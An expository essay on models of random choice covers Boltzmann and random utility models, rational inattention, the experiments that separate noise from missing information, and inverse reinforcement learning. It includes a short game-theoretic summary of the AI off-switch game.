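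The Boltzmann formula follows if the shocks are independent and have the extreme-value distribution, for which the probability that ε is at most x is exp(−e^(−x)). With two options, the agent takes option 1 when ε₂ is at most ε₁ + v₁ − v₂. For a given ε₁ = x, this has probability exp(−e^(−x) e^(v₂−v₁)). To average over x, multiply by the density of ε₁ and substitute z = e^(−x):

P(1) = ∫₀^∞ exp(−z(1 + e^(v₂−v₁))) dz = 1/(1 + e^(v₂−v₁))

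This is the formula with β = 1. Multiplying the shocks by 1/β gives the formula for any other β. The highest of several options' utilities also has an extreme-value distribution, so the same steps work when option 1 competes with many others. Daniel McFadden proved the converse, that independent shocks with a common distribution produce Luce's formula only if that distribution is extreme-value.

The shocks can also stay fixed for each person. McFadden (1976), in *Quantal Choice Analysis*, points out that one person who draws new tastes for every choice is formally equivalent to an experimenter picking someone at random from a population with fixed tastes. In the population, nobody behaves randomly, and β describes how much tastes vary from person to person.

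In the box problem, this reading assumes that agents already know what is in the box, and that the 12% who take an empty one do so because they like it at least $100 more than the analyst thinks. Such a hidden preference is hard to believe for a box but natural for a choice between a bus and a car.

Random utility excludes some behaviour. Suppose people choose A over B 70% of the time, B over C 70% of the time and C over A 70% of the time. Any ranking of the three options agrees with at most two of these choices, so the three probabilities cannot add up to more than 2. Here they add up to 2.1, so no distribution of tastes can produce them. McFadden gives the general version of this test, which becomes too hard to compute when there are more than a few options.

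### Values that the agent has not worked out

Matějka and McKay (2015) point out in *Rational Inattention to Discrete Choices* that nobody has a clear economic or psychological reason why taste shocks should follow the extreme-value distribution. Their derivation does not use taste shocks. Their agent has a prior over the values of its options and can learn more before choosing, but learning reduces its utility.

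The cost of learning comes from Christopher Sims, who introduced rational inattention to economics in papers of 1998 and 2003. The agent incurs a cost of λ for each unit by which it expects to reduce its uncertainty, measured by Shannon entropy. It can learn about anything, with any degree of precision. Matějka and McKay motivate this cost with an agent that incurs a fixed cost for each yes-or-no question it asks.

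The agent would waste money by distinguishing between two signals that lead it to the same action, so it needs at most one signal for each option. Each signal then amounts to a recommendation to choose that option. The agent's whole strategy is given by the probabilities P(i | v), the chance of choosing option i when the true values are v. Averaging these over the prior gives P(i), the overall chance of choosing i.

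Making option i slightly more likely when the values are v adds v_i to the agent's winnings and λ ln(P(i | v)/P(i)) to its information cost. At the optimum, the difference between the two must be the same for every option the agent uses, since otherwise it could gain by shifting some probability from one option to another. Solving for P(i | v) gives

P(i | v) = P(i) exp(v_i/λ) / Σ_j P(j) exp(v_j/λ)

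This is the Boltzmann formula with β = 1/λ, except that each option now has a weight P(i).

Suppose λ is $50 in the box problem, which makes the answer to an evenly balanced yes-or-no question worth about $35. With a prior of 0.4 that the box is full, the agent takes the box 37% of the time overall. The formula then gives

- 0.37e⁴ / (0.37e⁴ + 0.63e²) = 81% when the box is full;
- 0.37 / (0.37 + 0.63e²) = 7% when it is empty.

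These agree with the 37%, since 0.4 × 81% + 0.6 × 7% comes to about 37%.

When the agent's signal recommends the box, the agent believes the box is full with probability 0.88, so it values the box at $176 and takes it. When the signal recommends the cash, that probability is 0.12 and the agent values the box at $24. The agent always makes the best choice given its beliefs, and all the randomness in its choices comes from the signal.

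This agent wins $128 on average, the same as the plain Boltzmann chooser, but it pays about $15 for what it learns about the box, which leaves $113. Certainty would raise its winnings to $140 but cost $34, leaving about $106, so the agent does better with a signal that is sometimes wrong.

The derivation shows where the Boltzmann chooser's knowledge could come from. Like the earlier models that base the penalty for thinking on the information gained, it leaves out the computation itself.

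### The prior

If the agent cannot tell its options apart before it starts learning, every P(i) is the same. The weights then cancel, leaving the ordinary Boltzmann formula. In the box problem this happens when the prior is 0.5. At other priors, the agent favours whichever option looked better at the start.

| Prior that the box is full | Takes a full box | Takes an empty box |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | never | never |
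| 0.2 | 47% | 2% |
| 0.4 | 81% | 7% |
| 0.5 | 88% | 12% |
| 0.6 | 93% | 19% |
| 0.9 | always | always |

At a prior of 0.1 or 0.9, the agent is already so confident that no information is worth acquiring. The ordinary Boltzmann formula never gives an option a probability of exactly zero, but with Sims's information cost, zeros are common. *Rational Inattention, Optimal Consideration Sets and Stochastic Choice* (Caplin, Dean and Leahy, 2016) shows that the agent typically never considers many of its options.

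Doubling every payoff has the same effect as halving λ, so the agent learns more when more is at stake. In one of Sims's versions, the agent instead has a fixed capacity for information. The same formula describes its choices, but doubling the payoffs would not make them more accurate.

An analyst can check the formula without knowing the prior or the payoffs. Matějka and McKay show that testing two conditions is enough if the agent sometimes chooses each of at least three actions. First, the odds between two actions must not change when only the outcome of some other action changes. Second, when two actions lead to the same outcome, the odds between them must not depend on what that outcome is. Luce's axiom is stronger, because it doesn't allow the odds to depend on which action led to which outcome.

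### A second box with the same contents

In 1960, Gerard Debreu criticised Luce's axiom for how it handles options that are nearly the same. In the best-known version of his objection, a traveller is equally likely to take a train or a red bus. A bus company then adds a blue bus, and the traveller doesn't care about colour. Under the axiom, the odds between the train and the red bus stay even, so the chance of taking the train falls from a half to a third.

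The same problem arises with boxes. Suppose the agent can also choose a second box whose contents depend on the same statement as the first. With β = 0.02, a Boltzmann chooser's chance of taking an empty box rises from 12% to 21%, only because there are two. An inattentive agent that knows the boxes are identical treats them as one option, so its chance of taking one stays at 7% when they are empty and 81% when they are full.

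Random utility models can also avoid Debreu's objection if the taste shocks are correlated. In McFadden's example, people choose between a pony and a bicycle, and then a second bicycle in another colour becomes available. Tastes vary mostly between animals and machines, so anyone who prefers the pony to one bicycle will almost certainly prefer it to the other, and the pony keeps its share of the choices.

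The inattentive agent's choices depend on whether it expects the values of two options to move together. Matějka and McKay let the traveller choose between two buses, each equally likely to be fast (worth 1) or slow (worth 0), and a train that is worth 1/2 for certain. If the buses' speeds are perfectly correlated, the traveller treats them as a single option. If the correlation is negative enough, the traveller ignores the train and only tries to find out which bus is faster, even though both buses might be slow.

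Adding an option can also make an agent more likely to choose an existing one, which is impossible in a random utility model. Suppose the agent with a prior of 0.1, which never chooses the box, gets a third option, a bet that wins $1,000 if the statement is false and loses $1,000 if it is true. The bet looks attractive, but a wrong bet would lose so much that the agent checks the statement almost perfectly. When it finds that the statement is true, it takes the box, since $200 is more than $100. Its overall chance of choosing the box therefore rises from zero to about 10%. Matějka and McKay use a similar example to prove that no random utility model can always describe an inattentive agent.

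### An equivalence for one prior

Yet within a single choice problem, the inattentive agent's behaviour fits a random utility model perfectly. The weights P(i) can go into the exponent:

P(i | v) ∝ exp((v_i + λ ln P(i))/λ)

This is a Boltzmann chooser that values each option at v_i + λ ln P(i). In the box problem with a prior of 0.4, the λ ln P(i) term lowers the box's value by $27 relative to the cash. An analyst who saw 81% and 7% could conclude that the agent knows what is in the box, has the usual kind of taste shocks and dislikes boxes by $27.

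Fosgerau, Melo and colleagues (2017), in *Discrete Choice and Rational Inattention*, extended this from the Boltzmann formula to every random utility model of the standard additive kind, including models with normally distributed or correlated shocks. For each of these they constructed an information cost that leads an inattentive agent to choose with the same probabilities. They start from the average utility of the random utility agent,

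W(v) = E[max_i (v_i + ε_i)]

whose slope with respect to v_i is the probability of choosing i. A standard operation in convex analysis turns W into a function of the choice probabilities, which equals the average taste shock of the option the agent ends up choosing. Fosgerau and colleagues call this function a generalised entropy, and they put it wherever Sims's cost has Shannon entropy. For extreme-value shocks the two are the same, apart from a constant.

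The construction works because both agents have a reason to vary their choices. A random utility agent does so to take advantage of favourable shocks. An inattentive agent does so because it needs less information when its choice follows the true values less closely.

Correlated taste shocks correspond to learning about several options at once. For example, a shopper who looks at one vegetable in a supermarket learns something about how fresh the others are. In a simulation, Fosgerau and colleagues split five options, all equally good on average, into a group of three and a group of two. The agent chose each option in the larger group 22% of the time and each option in the smaller group 17% of the time. It chose the best option 35% of the time, compared with 28% under Shannon's cost. At least part of that improvement comes from a lower information cost, since the grouped cost is never higher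 than Shannon's for the same strategy.

*Discrete choice and rational inattention* (2020), the published version, states in its abstract that the equivalence holds only for a given prior. The agent's prior becomes a fixed set of adjustments to the utilities, and a different prior would need different adjustments. In the box problem, the supposed dislike of boxes is $107 at a prior of 0.2, $27 at 0.4 and zero at 0.5, and it becomes a liking of $27 at 0.6. An analyst who saw all four values would do better to assume that the agent's beliefs had changed. Adding the bet in the last example also changes the adjustment, because it changes the overall chance of choosing the box.

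Some information costs also fall outside the family that Fosgerau and colleagues construct. An agent with one of those costs may make choices that no random utility model matches, even at a single prior.

### When the analyst and the agent both lack information

Real choices probably involve both kinds of hidden information. A traveller knows that they hate buses, though the analyst doesn't, but may not know how long today's journey will take. Kristensen and Zhu (2026) model both kinds in *Identification of Rational Inattention—Additive Random Utility Models*. The agent knows part of each option's value from the start and must use attention to learn about the rest. The analyst sees only some of what determines each part.

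They then ask what an analyst could learn from unlimited data. With enough variation in the observable facts, the analyst can recover how those facts affect the options' values without knowing the agent's prior. The analyst can also recover the prior, but only if people have no unobserved differences. If they do, the analyst has to assume that their beliefs are not too far from the truth. So in the realistic case, the analyst may not be able to tell from choices alone whether people wanted something unusual or believed something false.

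*Estimation of Rational Inattention—Additive Random Utility Models* (Zhu, 2026) tests what happens if the analyst ignores the difference, using an experiment calibrated to Canadian travel choices. In this experiment, a good fit did not guarantee accurate estimates of preferences. A standard logit model, which assumes that travellers know everything, fitted the choices about as well as the combined model, but it was less accurate about how much travellers cared about uncertain travel time and how they would respond to a faster service.

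### Random choices in games

In games, players may have a reason to be unpredictable, and many equilibria involve random choice. John Harsanyi showed in 1973 that this randomness can be interpreted as hidden information. In his argument, called purification, each player's payoffs differ by a small amount that the other players cannot see.

Suppose two players each choose heads or tails. Ann wins $2 if both choose heads, $1 if both choose tails and nothing otherwise. Bob wins $1 if the choices differ. In the only equilibrium, Ann chooses heads half the time and Bob a third of the time. Each makes the other indifferent between heads and tails, so neither has a positive reason to randomise in those proportions.

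Each player now also gets a private bonus for choosing heads, equally likely to be anything from −10 to +10 cents. In equilibrium, Bob chooses heads only when his bonus is more than 3.3 cents, which happens 33.4% of the time. Ann chooses heads unless her bonus is below −0.3 cents, so she chooses it 51.7% of the time. Each player now has a definite best choice but seems to the other to be randomising. As the bonuses shrink, Bob's frequency of heads approaches a third and Ann's approaches a half. In the terminology of Harsanyi's earlier work, a player's bonus is their type.

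Quantal response equilibrium, which Richard McKelvey and Thomas Palfrey introduced in 1995, is usually a noise model. Each player follows the Boltzmann formula, or a similar one, and correctly predicts how often the others will make each choice. If β is 2 per dollar, Ann chooses heads 60% of the time and Bob 40%. The extra dollar makes Ann choose heads more often, which it does not do in the ordinary equilibrium. Bob chooses heads more than a third of the time only because he too makes errors.

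Hidden information can produce the same equilibrium. If each player has a private extreme-value taste shock for each choice and picks the best one given those shocks, the frequencies are again 60% and 40%. The mathematics is the same as in purification, except that the shocks are not small. As β goes to infinity, the shocks vanish and play approaches an ordinary equilibrium.

Philip Haile and colleagues showed in 2008 that quantal response equilibrium can fit any pattern of behaviour in any single game of this kind if the modeller is free to choose the distribution of the shocks. It yields predictions only if the modeller fixes the distribution, for example by using the Boltzmann formula with the same β in several games.

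### An irrational human as a rational one

*A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game* (Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues, 2017) applies a similar rewriting to a problem in AI safety. In the off-switch game, which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues introduced in 2016, a robot's goal is to do what is best for a human, but it is unsure whether an action would help or harm them. It can act, switch itself off, or let the human decide. The human knows the value of the action but sometimes makes the wrong decision.

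Hadfield-Menell and colleagues model the human's mistakes with the Boltzmann formula. Wängberg and colleagues assume only that the human makes the better of two choices with probability p. They then replace this human with a perfectly rational one whose utility function is the true one, u, with probability p and −u otherwise. A rational human with the utility function −u always makes the worse choice. Nature draws the utility function before play begins and the robot doesn't see it, so the model now represents the human's irrationality as a type.

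The robot can now compare its options. Switching off is worth 0. Let p⁺ and p⁻ be the probabilities that the action is good or bad, and let e⁺ and e⁻ be its average value in each case, so that e⁻ is negative. Then

- acting is worth p⁺e⁺ + p⁻e⁻;
- letting the human decide is worth p⁺r⁺e⁺ + p⁻a⁻e⁻.

Here r⁺ is the probability that the human is rational when the action is good, and a⁻ is the probability that the human is "anti-rational" when it is bad, and so lets the robot do harm. (The theorem as printed has the probability of a rational human in the last term, but the proof gives the version used here, which is the correct one.)

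Suppose the action is worth 10 with probability 0.6 and −10 otherwise. Acting at once is worth 2 on average. If the human is right 90% of the time, waiting is worth 0.6 × 0.9 × 10 − 0.4 × 0.1 × 10 = 5, so the robot should wait. If the human is right only 60% of the time, waiting is also worth 2, and the robot has no reason to prefer either. When the possible gain and loss are equal, as here, a robot that thinks the action is probably good should defer only to a human who is more likely to be right than the robot is.

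This calculation does not depend on why the human makes mistakes, and Wängberg and colleagues can use it for any beliefs the robot may have. But the replacement changes what the mistakes mean. When the utility function is −u, the human and the robot play a zero-sum game, in which each gains what the other loses, so a tired person who presses the wrong button is modelled as the robot's opponent.

The trick also works only with two choices. With three, a human who maximises −u picks the worst option, whereas a real person might pick the second best. A modeller could cover this case by adding more utility functions. A rational chooser can reproduce any pattern of choices in a single decision if the modeller draws a utility function favouring each option as often as the person picks that option.

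### What a rewriting can show

If every choice can be described as rational, such a description is no evidence that the person is rational, and it doesn't show that they were missing information. The same objection applied to Lipman's impossible worlds, which could explain almost any choice made on a single set of information.

These models are testable only if the modeller holds something fixed across situations. If the distribution of tastes is fixed, the 70% cycle cannot occur, and adding an option cannot make an existing one more popular. A fixed λ determines how an inattentive agent's choices change with its prior. Experiments can measure how often people's choices violate these predictions. Hess, Daly and Batley (2018) review random utility models in *Revisiting consistency with random utility maximisation* and conclude that the models can approximate many, but not all, of the behaviours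 that seem to contradict them.

Rewritings are still useful for calculation. They let Wängberg and colleagues apply ordinary game theory to an irrational human, and they let a researcher modelling an inattentive agent use the large literature on logit models. The rewritten story doesn't have to be true if all that matters is how often the person makes each choice.

The explanation for random choice does matter to anyone who wants to help the person choosing. Suppose half of all boxes are full, and three people each take a full box 88% of the time and an empty one 12% of the time. The first has unusual tastes, the second has an unsteady hand, and the third is rationally inattentive with λ = $50. The first two already know what is in the box, so a friend's offer to tell them is worthless. The same offer is worth $28 to the third, whose average winnings, net of the cost of information, would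 rise from $122 to $150.

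## Where the two kinds of model predict different behaviour

A man who sometimes chooses one of two things and sometimes the other may have trouble perceiving how they differ, or he may know exactly how they differ and find them almost equally desirable. The economists H. D. Block and Jacob Marschak gave these two possible explanations in 1960, as Caplin recounts in *Measuring and Modeling Attention* (2016). They thought the distinction could matter for predicting what people would do, but that they could not make it using their own data, which recorded only choices.

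An observer has to change the problem and watch how the choices change to tell the causes apart. In the examples below, the noise model is a Boltzmann chooser that responds to the true values with β = 0.02 per dollar. A chooser that responded to its own estimates would behave partly like a hidden-state agent.

### Difficulty, repetition, hints, stakes and doubt

A hidden-state agent's errors depend on how hard the problem is, while a Boltzmann chooser's depend on the gap in value between the options. Suppose an agent can swap $100 for a box that holds $200 if 91 is divisible by 7, which it is. Separately, it can swap $100 for a box that holds $200 if a certain 40-digit number is prime, which it also is. Both boxes are worth $100 more than the cash, so the Boltzmann chooser takes each of them 88% of the time. A hidden-state agent that can do short division always takes the first box, but it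 takes the second only if it already thought the number was probably prime. If the first box held $101 instead of $200, the hidden-state agent would still always take it, while the Boltzmann chooser would take it only slightly more than half the time.

The models also differ when an agent faces the same problem repeatedly. An agent that hasn't done the computation turns down a full box every time. The Boltzmann chooser turns it down 12% of the time, so it would turn it down three times in a row in only about one of every 600 series. An observer has to follow individuals to see this difference, because both models give the same group totals.

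Repeating a choice problem gives better evidence against noise than for it. An agent that reworks the problem each time with limited accuracy also makes independent errors, and people may even want to vary their choices. In an experiment on choice under risk that Adeney preregistered in June 2025, less than 15% of observations fitted a real preference for mixing the options, and about 75% fitted random choice. But random choice can come from errors in choosing as well as from a noisy signal.

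A hint that the statement is true makes the hidden-state agent switch to the box at once. The hint doesn't affect the Boltzmann chooser, which already responds to the box's true value. Extra time doesn't affect it either, unless the modeller lets β rise with thinking time. In that case, because β applies to every choice, extra time should help as much with a choice between $100 and $200 in cash as with a choice between $100 and the box.

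Higher stakes can make both agents more accurate. Suppose a box holds twice the cash on offer if it is full, the agent thinks it has a 0.4 chance of being full, and checking costs $30. Checking raises expected winnings by 40% of the cash on offer, so it is worthwhile only if the offer is more than $75. The table shows how often each agent takes a full box.

| Cash on offer | Hidden-state agent, checking costs $30 | Hidden-state agent, checking takes a century | Boltzmann chooser |
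|---|---|---|---|
| $50 | never | never | 73% |
| $100 | always | never | 88% |
| $1,000 | always | never | almost always |

A jump in accuracy, or no change at all, is hard to reconcile with a fixed β. A smooth rise fits either model, because an agent that can acquire precision in small steps also improves gradually.

Finally, people can say how sure they are. An agent that gives the box a 0.4 chance of being full can report that it doesn't know which option is better. The noise model contains no beliefs, so it makes no prediction about such reports. If people who express more doubt also make larger errors, a noise modeller has to add something to the model to explain why.

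### Choices matched with the truth

An observer who knows only that someone takes the box 37% of the time cannot tell whether that person knows anything about what is inside. Recording how often they take the box when it is full and how often they take it when it is empty helps. *Revealed Preference, Rational Inattention, and Costly Information Acquisition* (Caplin and Dean, 2014) works out what one can infer from such data without assuming any particular cost of information.

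Their first condition is that each choice must be the best one given what it reveals about the person's information. Suppose 40% of boxes are full, and someone takes 60% of the full ones and 50% of the empty ones. By Bayes's rule, 44% of the boxes they take are full, so these boxes are worth $89 on average, and the person should have taken the $100 in cash instead. Missing information can't explain this if the person knows how common full boxes are. A Boltzmann chooser fails the test in the same way if it is noisy enough, which in the box problem means a β below about 0.004 per dollar.

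The second condition compares different problems. In Caplin and Dean's example, two states are equally likely. In problem A, the right choice is worth 10 in one state and 20 in the other, and in problem B it is worth 10 in both. A wrong choice is worth nothing. Someone is right two thirds of the time in A and three quarters of the time in B, even though accuracy is worth more in A. Their average winnings in the two problems add up to 17.5. If they had swapped the information they used in the two problems, the total would have been about 17.9 at the same total information cost, so no information cost can explain their behaviour.

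Caplin and Dean prove that choices fit some cost of information if and only if they meet both conditions. The proof allows for the possibility that a person knows more than their choices reveal, in which case the revealed information is a garbling of what they know.

### Counting coloured balls

*Experimental Tests of Rational Inattention* (Dean and Neligh, 2018) reports four experiments in which students saw 100 red and blue balls on a screen, then chose between options whose payoffs depended on the number of red balls. They had no time limit, so anyone who counted carefully could always choose correctly, but very few did. As in the box problem, the students had all the data and had to decide how much to work out.

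One experiment varied the difficulty of a choice while keeping the value of choosing correctly the same. The 23 students could win $10 by choosing one option if there were 50 or fewer red balls and the other if there were more. They were right more often when the number of red balls was further from 50, by about three percentage points per ball. The Boltzmann chooser would be equally accurate in every case, because the right choice is always worth $10 more than the wrong one.

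Another experiment varied how likely each state was. The 54 students knew that there were either 47 or 53 red balls, and a correct choice again earned $10. When the two numbers were equally likely, students facing 53 red balls wrongly chose the option for 47 29% of the time. When they knew that 47 was 85% likely, this rose to 51%. A chooser that responds only to the true values would make this mistake equally often in both cases.

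The third comparison tested whether adding an option can make people choose an existing one more often. Matějka and McKay's model predicts that it can, and random utility models rule it out. There were 49 or 51 red balls, with equal probability, and the students won points that raised their chance of a $20 prize. Option a always gave 50 points. Option b gave slightly more if there were 51 red balls and 10 or 20 points less if there were 49. With only these options, students facing 51 red balls chose b 28% of the time. Dean and Neligh then added option c, which gave 100 points for 49 red balls and none for 51. This made finding out the number much more useful, and students facing 51 red balls chose b 56% of the time. Only 28 students took part, divided among four versions of the payoffs, and the increase was small in one version. But it was statistically significant overall and for 39% of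 the individual students.

The experiment on stakes is less favourable to the standard information cost. When the reward for a correct choice increased from 5 to 95 points towards a $40 prize, the 52 students' accuracy rose only from 67% to 75%. A Boltzmann chooser or an agent with Sims's cost that was right 67% of the time for 5 points would be right practically every time for 95. Pooling students with different abilities can exaggerate this mismatch, but the mismatch also appears within individual students. Dean and Neligh compared pairs of reward levels for the same student and found that, in 221 comparisons, accuracy rose significantly less than Sims's cost predicts in 66 and significantly more in only 8.

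Sims's cost also fails to match the results of the experiment on difficulty, because it makes all states with the same payoffs equally easy to recognise. *Rationally Inattentive Behavior* (Caplin, Dean and Leahy, 2019) therefore proposes a wider family of costs, in which some states can be harder to tell apart and people can respond less strongly to rewards. These costs fit more behaviour but give the modeller more to adjust.

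In the experiment on stakes, 81% of the students showed no significant violation of either of Caplin and Dean's conditions. This is weak support for hidden-state models in particular, because a Boltzmann chooser also meets both conditions. With two equally likely states and equal rewards, the conditions require only that people are right at least half the time and don't become less accurate as rewards rise. The experiments on difficulty, prior beliefs and the added option are much better evidence that students lacked information about the state.

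### Knowing the state but acting imprecisely

Flynn and Sastry (2023), in *Strategic Mistakes*, make the related criticism that existing tests are one-sided, because they show that the data fit models of learning but not that other models fail. In their model, the agent knows the state, but choosing precisely takes effort. For example, a firm might know exactly how strong demand is and still set its price carelessly.

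For a finite set of actions, the cost is

Σ_θ λ(θ)π(θ) Σ_x φ(p(x | θ))

where π(θ) is the probability of state θ and p(x | θ) is the chance that the agent takes action x in that state. The function φ is convex, so concentrating on a few actions costs more than spreading choices evenly. The weight λ(θ) sets how costly precision is in each state. If φ(p) = p ln p and the weight is the same in every state, the result is Boltzmann choice with β = 1/λ.

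The weights can also represent planning. An agent that has to prepare for every state in advance pays for each plan whether or not it uses it. Flynn and Sastry represent this by setting λ(θ) = λ/π(θ), which gives

P(x | θ) ∝ exp(π(θ)u(x, θ)/λ)

Suppose a firm assigns a probability of 0.9 to normal conditions and 0.1 to a crisis, and in each state the better of two actions is worth $100 more than the other. If λ is $20, the firm chooses correctly 99% of the time in normal conditions but only 62% of the time in a crisis, because it recognises the crisis but has no good plan for it.

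A firm that is slow to recognise a crisis would also make more mistakes in one, so the pattern of errors may look the same. Announcing that the crisis has begun could distinguish the two cases, because it helps a firm that must learn the state but not one that already knows the state and lacks a plan. Asking firms about their beliefs could also distinguish them, since the first firm makes its mistakes when it is wrong or unsure about the state, whereas the second makes them while describing the state correctly. Flynn and Sastry point out that models of learning predict beliefs and actions together, but that researchers in this field usually test only the actions because they treat beliefs as unobservable.

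A hidden-state modeller can reply that a missing plan is something the firm has not worked out. In Ilut and Valchev's model, for example, the household sees its situation exactly but does not know the best response to it. Comparing a firm's mistakes across several crises would help to distinguish this account from Flynn and Sastry's. A firm with a mistaken plan repeats the same mistake in each crisis until it thinks again, while a firm that acts imprecisely makes different mistakes from one crisis to the next.

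Flynn and Sastry argue that their model can also accommodate the experiment with the added option, if adding an option changes the weight. But no weight can make an agent that knows the state choose the better of two options less than half the time. Before Dean and Neligh added option c, students facing 51 red balls chose b only 28% of the time, although it was the better option. Their choices make sense if they didn't know how many red balls there were, because b paid less than a on average. Imprecise action may still explain some of their other errors.

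### Lotteries without the risk

People tend to value a 10% chance of winning $25 at more than its average payoff of $2.50, and a 90% chance at less than $22.50. With losses, they tend to seem risk-averse when the loss is unlikely and risk-seeking when it is likely. Psychologists call this the fourfold pattern. The usual explanation is prospect theory, in which people act as if small probabilities were larger than they are and large ones smaller.

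Benjamin Enke and Thomas Graeber offered a different explanation in *Cognitive Uncertainty* (2023). People may be unsure how much a lottery is worth to them, so their answers stay close to some default. Someone who gives a weight of 0.7 to the average payoff and 0.3 to a default of $12.50 would value the 10% chance at $5.50 and the 90% chance at $19.50. With losses, the same weights produce the other half of the pattern. Gabaix and Laibson's model of imperfect foresight uses the same kind of averaging.

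Enke and Graeber asked people how unsure they were that their choices were the best ones, and made some problems more complex. According to Oprea's *Decisions Under Risk are Decisions Under Complexity* (2024), they concluded that this uncertainty accounts for much of the fourfold pattern, and for errors in forecasting and belief updating. A noise model that leaves out doubt would not have predicted this link.

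Oprea tested the idea by removing the risk. He described each lottery as 100 boxes, such as 90 that each held $25 and 10 that held nothing. In the lottery, the subject received the contents of one box drawn at random. In its "mirror", the subject received the average of all 100 boxes, which in this case is $22.50. A mirror is therefore like the box problem with all the data supplied. The subject still has to work out the mirror's value, but that value is certain, so risk preferences cannot justify any other valuation.

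In the main experiment, 184 people recruited online valued 12 lotteries and their mirrors by choosing between each one and a series of alternatives. The fourfold pattern was 97% as strong in the mirrors as in the lotteries, and loss aversion, the tendency to give losses more weight than gains, was about 80% as strong. People who showed these patterns more strongly in the lotteries tended to show them more strongly in the mirrors too (correlation 0.62). Only 14% of people showed them in the lotteries but not in the mirrors.

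Oprea also changed the stakes and the arithmetic. Among 113 students who could win five times as much, the fourfold pattern was weaker in both lotteries and mirrors but did not disappear. Because the participants changed along with the rewards, we can't tell how much the rewards mattered. With 90 other people, Oprea used four boxes instead of 100 and sometimes easier dollar amounts, which made little difference. He suggests that people are avoiding the effort of setting up the problem properly rather than the sums.

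The patterns were stronger in people who answered quickly, gave different answers when a task was repeated, or doubted that they had chosen well. The doubts support the hidden-state account, and the changing answers suggest that if people had a default in mind, they combined it with a new, imprecise estimate each time.

### The dispute over the mirrors

Banki, Simonsohn and colleagues (2025), in *Decisions under Risk Are Decisions under Complexity: Comment*, blamed the results on a confusing experiment. Three quarters of Oprea's subjects had answered at least one comprehension question about the instructions incorrectly. Most of the remaining quarter valued mirrors at their exact worth and lotteries as prospect theory predicts.

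Uri Simonsohn, one of the critics, expanded on the argument on the blog Data Colada. In Oprea's data, 21% of participants gave incoherent valuations, such as valuing a 10% chance of $25 above a 90% chance. Even among those who had made no mistakes on the questions, 12.4% did so. The figure in earlier experiments was about 3%.

Simonsohn explains the mirrors with a noise model. A person who picks a value at random between $0 and $25 will average $12.50, so they will overvalue a mirror worth $2.50 and undervalue one worth $22.50, as a Boltzmann chooser with β = 0 would. Carelessness could also explain the correlation, since someone who answers carelessly in one task will probably do so in the other.

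In his *Initial Reply to Banki, Simonsohn, Walatka and Wu* (2025), Oprea objected that the critics had changed the statistic, from means to medians, as well as the sample. Among people who made no mistakes on the questions, the mean valuation of mirrors still differed from the exact value in the direction prospect theory predicts, in every task that tested the fourfold pattern or loss aversion. About three quarters of all deviations were in that direction, and the correlation between lotteries and mirrors remained strong. He added that the questions were meant to train people, and that people's error rate fell sharply as they answered them.

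Both sets of figures can be right. If most people value a mirror correctly and the rest give answers nearer the middle of the scale, the median error is zero and the mean error is not. But errors that are mostly in one direction don't rule out random answers. Someone picking uniformly at random between $0 and $25 would overvalue a $2.50 mirror 90% of the time and a $6.25 mirror 75% of the time. Oprea reports three quarters, which is close to what carelessness alone could produce.

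The experiment therefore shows that something very like the fourfold pattern can arise without risk. Neither the experiment nor Oprea's finding about inconsistent answers settles whether people were making cautious estimates or answering at random. People with less precise estimates have a reason to rely more on a default, so both explanations predict a stronger pattern among people whose answers vary more.

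A choice between two options is a better test, because random answers then pull the results towards an even split and cannot make most people prefer a 10% chance of $25 to $2.50 in cash. George Wu, another of the critics, ran such an experiment. According to Data Colada, participants took more risks for unlikely gains than for likely ones when choosing lotteries, but their choices with mirrors showed no such difference. Only about half of participants took the 10% lottery, so the results do not fully support prospect theory. Oprea cites an experiment by Ferdinand Vieider in which simple choices between two options were nearly the same for mirrors as for lotteries. The two experiments conflict, and finding out why would require a common design.

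### Errors that neither model explains

Poverty seems to affect how well people think about matters unrelated to money. Flynn and Sastry cite a 2013 study by Anandi Mani and colleagues in which people did worse on abstract tests after reminders of how hard financial decisions are for the poor, or at times of year when their income was low. Flynn and Sastry argue that models of learning can't easily explain this, because income is almost irrelevant to the test. Their own model fits if the weight on precision rises when income falls. A hidden-state modeller could just as easily let the cost of thinking rise. Either way, the modeller builds the observed effect into the formula without explaining why it occurs.

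Confident mistakes are a more serious problem for both models. In a well-known puzzle, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but then the bat would cost $1.10 and the total would be $1.20. The correct answer is 5 cents. Random error would not make so many people give the same wrong answer, especially when the right one is easy to check.

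A hidden-state modeller can say that people who get the bat-and-ball problem wrong haven't worked out the price of the ball. That explains why they don't know the answer, but not why they would feel sure of a wrong one. If an agent has an accurate prior and updates correctly, the claims it considers 95% likely must turn out true 95% of the time. A person who is that confident and usually wrong must therefore have an inaccurate prior or update incorrectly. The modeller can assume a false prior, or a faulty method that subtracts $1 from $1.10 and stops there, but that assumption would then be the whole explanation for the misplaced confidence.

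Someone who is sure of the wrong answer also gives misleading results on several of the tests that separate the models. They report no doubt, and extra time and higher stakes may not help because they see nothing left to work out. An observer might therefore conclude that nothing is hidden from them, even though they may change their answer as soon as someone adds up the two prices for them.

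## Inferring goals from imperfect behaviour

Inverse reinforcement learning is the attempt to infer an agent's goals from its behaviour. An observer looks for the reward that best explains the behaviour, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning starts from a reward. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell published early algorithms for this in 2000. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) explain in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that learning the reward can be more useful than copying the behaviour. With the reward, a machine can outperform the person it learned from and pursue the same goal in a new environment.

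People make mistakes, so the observer also needs a model of their mistakes. A Bayesian observer gives each candidate reward R a probability

P(R | actions) ∝ P(R) × Π_t P(a_t | s_t, R)

where a_t is the action the person took in situation s_t. Everything the observer assumes about mistakes goes into the last factor. Most methods use the Boltzmann formula there, with the total future reward of each action as its value. *The Neuro-Symbolic Inverse Planning Engine (NIPE)* (2023), which infers people's goals from written descriptions of their actions, uses it too, while noting that it accounts only for non-systematic errors.

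### A dislike of boxes

Suppose an observer knows that the box holds $200 and watches the agent take the $100 in cash five times in a row. The observer assumes Boltzmann errors around the true values, with β = 0.02 per dollar, and that the agent either cares only about money or also dislikes boxes as much as losing $200. The agent would take the cash 12% of the time if it cared only about money, and 88% of the time if it also disliked boxes. Each refusal of the box therefore multiplies the odds of a dislike by 7.4. If the observer initially thought the dislike a thousand times less likely than its absence, they would think it 22 times more likely after five refusals.

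The observer could instead suppose that the agent is careless, and lower β. This doesn't help much, because even at β = 0 the agent would take the box half the time. Ten refusals are almost 300 times more likely if the agent has the dislike than if it is completely careless.

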